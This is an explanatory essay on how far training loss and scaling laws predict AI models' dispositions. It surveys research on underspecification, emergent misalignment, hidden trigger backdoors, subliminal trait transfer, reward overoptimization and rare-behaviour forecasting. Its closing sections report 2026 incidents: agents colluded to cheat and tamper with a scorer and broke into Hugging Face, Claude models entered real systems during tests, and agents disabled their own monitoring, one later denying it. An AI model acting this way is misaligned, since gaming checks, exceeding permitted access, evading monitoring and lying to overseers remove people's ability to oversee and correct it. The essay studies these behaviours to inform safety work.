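Experiments show that training doesn't always lead to the same solution. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer. On new examples of the same kind, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

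McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs in which the subject and object change places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used syntax, while the others treated a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. Ignoring word order had barely lowered their scores on the standard test.

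D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. This differs from the more familiar problem where the wrong solution scores best on the data. One system for diagnosing skin cancer, for instance, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training photographs, so a model had to use them to get the best possible score.

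An underspecified procedure can return either a good model or a bad one with an equally high score. D'Amour and colleagues found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, where changing only the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) could change how a model did on more demanding tests. This is partly encouraging, because it suggests that developers can often select for better behaviour without accepting a worse score.

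These studies matched models on test scores, whereas Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, matched them on loss. They used artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats. They trained one transformer normally and another with an extra objective designed to make it less useful for later tasks without raising its loss. They also considered an imaginary model that looks up the correct probabilities. They then tested how well a simple classifier could identify grammatical categories from each model's internal representations.

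| | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to spoil later use | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the worst results despite its perfect loss. Liu and colleagues also found that larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss, and that a model could keep improving on later tasks after its loss had stopped falling. They proved that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training keeps moving a model towards flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly. In their experiments, flatter models also performed better.

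Liu and colleagues' models had nearly reached the lowest possible loss, while models trained on real text had not. As Mayilvahanan's group found, models trained on the same real data tend to have similar abilities at the same loss. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this pattern depends partly on training models in the ordinary way, because researchers can break it by deliberately training them differently.

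In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, so that "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" All the question examples in training fitted both the English rule, which moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, and a simpler rule based on word order. They tested the models on sentences for which the two rules produce different questions.

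Of 80 six-layer models that differed only in their random seed, most scored 100% on the test, and some scored 0% because they applied the wrong rule every time. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. Adding layers made the models more consistent, but which rule they followed still depended on the seed.

Zhao and colleagues also partly reset a Qwen model with half a billion parameters in 80 random ways, then continued training each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. The distribution of training losses had a single smooth peak, but the MMLU scores fell into two groups, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. The copies in the lower group had not learned to answer in the required format. When the model was three times as large, every copy learned the format, so scale can sometimes remove the role of chance. *Emergent Capabilities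 Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar random jumps during the training of other small models, and traces them to the point when a model learns the attention patterns a task requires.

The same ambiguity can arise with goals, though grammar is very different from honesty and all of these experiments used models far smaller than current ones. If the people who grade a model's answers are always right, "tell the truth" and "say what the grader believes" earn the same marks. The two policies produce different answers only when a grader is wrong, so good performance up to that point is no evidence about which one the model has learned.

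### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Developers sometimes fine-tune a finished model for a specialised task. In February 2025, researchers reported that this could change the model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the task. They call the effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. The journal version of their work is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

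Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the assistant didn't mention. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when users asked about other things, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an annoying husband. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. With GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

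In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have a similar effect. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intention the examples imply. A formula that counts parameters and tokens would give almost the same prediction for each of these datasets, even though some of them differ only in how the user words the request.

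They also produced models that were misaligned only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular word. A developer who tested such a model without the trigger would find nothing wrong. This is the averaging problem again, since a rare trigger would hardly affect an average over ordinary prompts.

The percentages depend on the test. Another AI model judged the answers, and misaligned answers were more common when the question's format resembled the training examples. Betley and colleagues say their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. But other researchers have since found the effect in several families of models and with other training material, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

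Emergent misalignment also provides some evidence that a model's loss and its behavior are not completely independent. In most of the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell. Changing the training schedule did not make the model behave meaningfully better at a similar loss. So for a given model and dataset, the loss was a good guide to how much the model's behavior had changed.

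However, this loss was measured on the harmful examples, where a low loss means that the model has learned to give dangerous advice. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on secure code instead, its performance on the task improved without the steady rise in misalignment. A developer who knew only that the loss had fallen could not have told whether misalignment was rising too.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

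Reading the training data doesn't always fill this gap. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. Before this training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time. Afterwards, it did so more than 60% of the time, according to the journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

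Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher had learned to write insecure code, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. The student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of well-behaved teachers. In another experiment, the student trained on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, from which the researchers had filtered any sign of misalignment. It gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

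The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could influence each other, but they reportedly share the same starting weights. Putting the numbers in a student's prompt, instead of training it on them, had no effect. Evidently the lists contained no coded message about owls that any model could read.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. When the student minimises its squared error, the core of the argument is short. Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that learning to love owls changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. Now the student takes a step of gradient descent to match those outputs. Its parameters move in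 the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's change, take the product of the two:

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher unless JΔ is zero. This holds even if the input has no connection with owls. But the student and teacher must have the same J, which is why they need the same starting point.

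The theorem covers one small training step, while real fine-tuning takes many larger ones. Nature Asia also notes that traits such as a favourite animal are simple and that the mechanism remains unclear. Even so, the experiments suggest that ignoring content is a more serious limitation of scaling laws than it seemed. A developer who used a scaling law and also had people read all the training data would still miss a trait like this one. The developer would also need to know which model had written the data.

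### What a low loss does require

The best reply to the claim of independence is that people wrote most of the text models are trained on, and they wrote it because they wanted things. To predict the next line of a confession, an advertisement or a ransom note, a model has to infer what the author wants. A model with a very low loss must therefore have learned a good deal about honesty, cruelty and loyalty, and about which traits tend to occur together. On this view, a model trained on human text is unlikely to have values that no human would recognise.

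Low loss rules out some possibilities, but it requires a model to be able to continue the words of either a swindler or a victim, depending on the context. It doesn't determine which of them the model will resemble when a company turns it into an assistant.

Emergent misalignment fits this picture fairly well. Betley and colleagues describe work by another group that found a feature for a "toxic persona" inside a model. Fine-tuning on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. If this explanation is right, the 6,000 examples made the model more likely to act like a kind of villainous character it had already learned about from other text.

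The reply becomes stronger if separately trained models organise this knowledge in the same way. The similar representations that Simon and colleagues cite suggest they might, and emergent misalignment has appeared in models from OpenAI, Alibaba, Google and Meta. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes experiments in which models were fine-tuned to follow one value and tested for changes in their behaviour on others, across 66 values in all. It reports initial evidence of a "value space" that different models share. If further work confirms this, researchers may be able to apply what they learn about one model's values to another.

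This convergence has limits. McCoy's 100 copies of BERT split into groups with different strategies even though they began from the same pretrained weights. Subliminal learning mostly fails between different base models, so what these models share doesn't extend to the details of their parameters. More importantly, two models can represent values in the same way and still have different values, just as an honest person and a liar can agree about what a lie is.

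### Does pretraining still matter after post-training?

The fine-tuning experiments show how much a few thousand examples can change a model's behavior. Post-training therefore makes pretraining loss an even weaker guide to how the model will behave with users.

Scale still matters, though. Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models and more common in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, so the same harmful training had more effect on more capable models. Some dispositions also depend on ability. For example, a model that can't keep its story consistent can't deceive anyone for long, even if it is disposed to. Loss and disposition are therefore not strictly independent. It is more defensible to say that we can infer very little about a model's disposition from its loss without also knowing its training data, its post-training and how it behaved in tests.

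Post-training doesn't erase all the effects of pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that the last stretch of pretraining affected how easily later training could change a model's tendency to refuse requests. Two exploratory tests of broader values found no consistent effect. In the test for sycophancy, the models ranked differently depending on whether the researchers scored the probabilities of set answers or the models' written replies. This illustrates that dispositions are much harder to measure than loss, even in a finished model.

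*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found more persistent effects in reward models, which developers build from pretrained models and use to score an assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. The reward models kept value biases from pretraining that further training on people's preferences did not easily remove. The finding supports the view that pretraining shapes dispositions, but it doesn't support using loss to predict them, because the paper attributes the biases to the vast amount of pretraining text. It concludes that developers who pick an open model to build on are choosing its values as well as its performance.

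## Can a model's behaviour be forecast without knowing its mechanism?

A developer can try to forecast a model's behaviour without starting from the loss or knowing what happens inside the model. Christiano advised forecasting abilities by extrapolating the scores people care about, and a developer can try the same with behaviour. The developer counts how often a model flatters, cheats or gives dangerous help, finds out how that frequency changes with training, size or use, and extends the trend. At least two groups have turned this idea into a formula and tested it beyond the range of the data they fitted.

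### Optimising against an imperfect judge

Developers train against reward models because having people grade every answer would be too expensive, but a reward model only approximates what people want. Training hard enough for a high score will produce answers that score well without being good. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

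Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this happens. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and optimised a language model against these smaller models.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the imitation picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from the original model's, they used the KL divergence: take the answers that come out after optimisation, find how many times likelier each has become, and average the logarithms. For best-of-n this is simply ln n − (n−1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence,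 they found that the true reward R, counted from the starting model, followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how fast the imitation's mistakes reduce the gain. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation makes the answers worse. With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this.

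| Answers to choose from, n | KL divergence, nats | d | True reward, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The imitation's own score would keep rising down the whole table, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so one could predict the best true reward attainable with a reward model of a given size. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence.

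Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods' results too, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve when GPT-4 is the judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law that accounts for how much preference data the reward model learned from. This law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments, but a close fit is weaker evidence than a forecast like the one for n = 60,000.

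This is a real law of behaviour, and it says when to stop training, which is a useful thing to know. It doesn't say what the bad answers will be like. In other experiments Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, but nothing in the formula refers to length. A reward model standing in for people also leaves out any gap between what human judges approve and what they actually want. (The S-shaped curves for reinforcement learning have a related weakness. They predict the score itself, so they could look excellent while a model was exploiting the scorer.)

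Gao and colleagues noted that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose. They thought it entirely plausible that later systems would be, and warned that their scaling laws might then break down.

### From a small test to a large deployment

Gao's curves describe averages, which don't show rare behaviour. Testing can miss it too. If a developer tries 1,000 requests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or about 3 million failures in a billion requests.

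Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of the same 1,000 requests. A response either contains the bad behaviour or doesn't, but each request has some probability of producing it, and that probability is rarely exactly zero. A request that a model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability, p, for every test request, and look at how the largest value grows as the number of requests, n, increases. They found that

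−ln p_max ≈ c·n^−k

where c and k are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. This is a power law again. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two thirds of its value. If it keeps falling by the same factor, the riskiest of 100,000 requests will have a chance of about 1 in 60, and the riskiest of a million about 1 in 15.

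The form of the law comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use the theory to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels. It applies to many kinds of data because the tails of many distributions look alike, so Jones and colleagues did not need to explain why a model complies with one request and refuses another.

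Their main test concerned requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests and not only the riskiest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method, and underestimates are the worse mistake in a safety forecast.

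The researchers also tried to forecast the model's dispositions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a company writes for an assistant) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They tried to predict what share of system prompts would make the model choose the misaligned answer, using samples in which none had. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for forecasts based on a bell curve.

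A factor of 11 is poor by the standards of loss forecasts, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would much rather have it than nothing. The method's assumptions are a more serious limit. Someone has to name the behaviour in advance and be able to recognise it. The test requests must also come from the same distribution as the real ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. The multiple-choice answers may not match what the model would do when it can act. Finally, the largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a popular model handles billions of requests.

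### Do dispositions change smoothly with size?

Both methods study a model that already exists. A developer planning the next one would like to know how its dispositions will differ.

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, then tested models of different sizes on them. Larger models were more sycophantic. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's stated view on more than 90% of questions about philosophy and language-processing research. More reinforcement learning also made models more likely to say they didn't want to be shut down. These looked like trends that could be extrapolated.

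Other trends from the same period did not last. A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected 11 tasks on which larger models did worse, including the hindsight-neglect test that GPT-4 later passed. When Jason Wei and colleagues tried the tasks on a Google model trained with five times more compute than any in the contest, performance still fell with size on only four. On six, it fell and then recovered, so anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have got the direction wrong.

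In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether each model's choices fitted a single scale of value. The choices of more capable models fitted better. Some of the scales put a higher value on lives in some countries than in others, and more capable models seemed less likely to choose outcomes in which their values were changed. However, these were answers to forced choices, and a model that ranks outcomes consistently on a questionnaire may not act on that ranking.

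Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked whether models fail by consistently aiming at the wrong thing or by being erratic. They put each question to a model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence here means variance's share of the total error. It ranges from 0, for a model that always picks the same wrong option, to 1, for a model whose mistakes are all scatter.

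In every task Hägele and colleagues tested, from science questions to programming, incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Even among answers to the same question, the longer ones were more erratic. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently nearly every time. The effect of size depended on the experiment. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

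Incoherence here is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model can become more incoherent while becoming less erratic. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.05 of each. The large model has half the variance and a quarter of the total error, but its incoherence is 50%, compared with 25% for the small one. This also removes most of the conflict with Mazeika's result, because larger models can rank short descriptions of outcomes more consistently while variance accounts for a growing share of their remaining error on long tasks.

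Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism, and all their tasks had a clear right answer. They noted an important exception for models trained on an objective that differs from the one developers intended. As such a model gets better, scatter shrinks, and the difference between the two objectives could account for most of the remaining error.

Models' dispositions follow trends, but there are no constants that anyone could rely on to predict how the next model will behave. Developers can also change a trend unintentionally, because post-training on a few thousand examples can alter a model's behaviour far outside the subject of those examples, as happened in emergent misalignment.

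### The case for control without understanding

Developers may still have enough control without forecasting a model's behaviour, because they can test and correct the model. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, argued this in their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

Pope and Belrose begin with how people raise children. Parents can't see or edit a child's brain. They can only offer examples, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. In their view, developers are in a much better position, because they can read and change every parameter of a model, and gradient descent works out which changes will produce the behaviour they want. Developers also control everything the model sees. They can run a huge number of experiments in simulated settings and reset the model's memory after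 each, so that it can't adapt to being tested. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by the researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes their argument that if a model secretly planned to kill its makers, gradient descent would repurpose the circuitry behind the plan to improve performance.

None of this requires interpretability. Nate Soares objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having the parameters is very different from understanding them. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, because optimising a system with full access to its parameters gives better control than optimising it from outside, even if the person doing it "has no idea how the system functions internally".

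I think that's right as far as it goes, and μP is a fair example of it.

The argument about secret plans is weaker. Gradient descent changes a circuit only through the circuit's effect on the model's outputs during training, and Reizinger and colleagues used an artificial language to show how little this can determine about the model's behaviour on other inputs. A plan that stayed idle during training would waste some capacity, so there would be pressure against it, but a general skill at working out what graders want would be used and rewarded throughout training.

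Soares's main objection is that both sides expect good behaviour so far. Natural selection favoured squirrels that reproduced, and no squirrel has invented birth control, but we can infer little from that about what much cleverer squirrels would do. He expects a capable model to know what people want. He also expects its motives to match their wishes in the narrow range of situations where people trained it, but the two may differ once the situations and its abilities change. Even Newton's mechanics failed at high energies after two centuries of confirmation. Physicists could correct it afterwards, but Soares doubts that people would get that chance with an AI able to overpower them.

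Pope answers that evolution differs from gradient descent in exactly the details that explain why humans use birth control, so the analogy supports no inference. He and Belrose also argue that human values are easy for a network to learn and act on, so a model would acquire them well before it became dangerous. This claim about the order in which things develop during training may be true, but someone would have to know a good deal about how training works to establish it. The argument for doing without understanding therefore depends on some understanding of training.

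Byrnes finds many of the optimistic claims plausible for AI trained like current language models. But he argues that resetting a model after each experiment doesn't help if future systems keep learning as they work, because they will change after they are tested.

### Steam engines

People have before now controlled powerful machines without a theory of how they worked. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of what such engines could do in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Over that period, engineers made engines several times more efficient.

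Some methods of eighteenth-century steam engine builders resemble those of AI developers. Around 1770 John Smeaton built a small experimental engine, ran well over a hundred trials, varying one thing at a time, and drew up a table of proportions for engines of different sizes. The large engines he then built did about twice as much work per unit of coal as typical engines of the day. But small models could also mislead. James Watt noticed that a model Newcomen engine used far more steam for its size than a real one, partly because a small cylinder has more surface for its volume and so loses heat faster.

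This history supports Belrose and Pope, since measurement and trial produced a century of useful, improving and mostly controllable engines. But boilers also exploded. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi, not long after a hasty repair to one of its boilers, killing more than a thousand people. Records of coal burned and water pumped showed how efficient an engine was, but not whether its boiler was about to burst, which depended on corroded plates, bad valves and low water.

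Better materials, inspection and building codes, rather than thermodynamics, did most to end the boiler explosions, with help from research into why boilers burst. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, with money from the US government, tested the popular theories and disproved several, including the idea that water turned into explosive hydrogen. The investigators needed to understand how boilers failed, but they didn't need a general theory of heat. This suggests that for AI, a little of the right mechanistic knowledge might be more useful than a complete science of learning.

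The comparison with boilers is too favourable to AI in two ways. Boilers exploded often and one at a time, so engineers usually survived and had many failures to learn from. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, which a boiler can't do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

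### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated with the safety lab Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack, which grew out of the cheating. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest.

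The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they had broken in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had first reported that the agents did it to steal solutions. Some did want solutions, but the most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if it detected cheating. They only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Finding these motives required reading the agents' reasoning as well as counting outcomes, but it did not require a mechanistic account of the network.

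The incident looks very much like what Gao and colleagues had warned of, a system capable enough to manipulate its judge. It fits the main forecast of Hägele and colleagues less well, because hundreds of agents pursuing one unintended goal for days is not much like an industrial accident. It does match their exception for objectives that differ from what developers intended. The agents were in contact with each other, so they don't count as hundreds of independent examples.

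Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Belrose and Pope had counted on simulated tests to reveal how a model would act in the world, but these models treated the real world as a simulation.

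The company found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or one in every 47,000. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of catching any. The scan missed the fourth case, which dated from January and was discovered only in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found the same four cases and no others as serious.

In October OpenAI disclosed two more cases, both from internal coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out their tasks, and that one later denied it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI did not class the cases among its most severe. OpenAI was the first company to publish an accurate forecast of a large model's loss, but it said it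 had no satisfying explanation for what these agents did, suggesting only that they might have been too persistent. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, also describes the reason as still unknown.

### Had anyone forecast them?

Many people had warned that something of this kind could happen. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI some months before the July attack, and according to The Decoder it documented dozens of earlier incidents. But nobody seems to have published a forecast of how often the 2026 incidents would happen, when any of them would happen, or which model was likely to cause one.

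It is doubtful whether the method of Jones and colleagues could have supplied one for July. Their formula treats each request as a separate draw, whereas the agents influenced one another. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one agent in 1,000 would set up a forbidden message board by itself. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

A forecaster who knew the rate would have expected one or two offenders, but more than 50 agents posted on the board within a few hours of the first message. Predicting that would require knowing how readily agents take up each other's ideas, which tests on single agents don't measure.

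Companies have to decide whether their models are safe enough to use, and they currently argue partly from past experience. In its risk report, Anthropic cites its record with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the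 risk were higher.

This makes the safety judgement depend largely on forecasting abilities, which developers can do with moderate success, and hardly at all on forecasting dispositions. It also means the judgement stops being valid as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that the relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.
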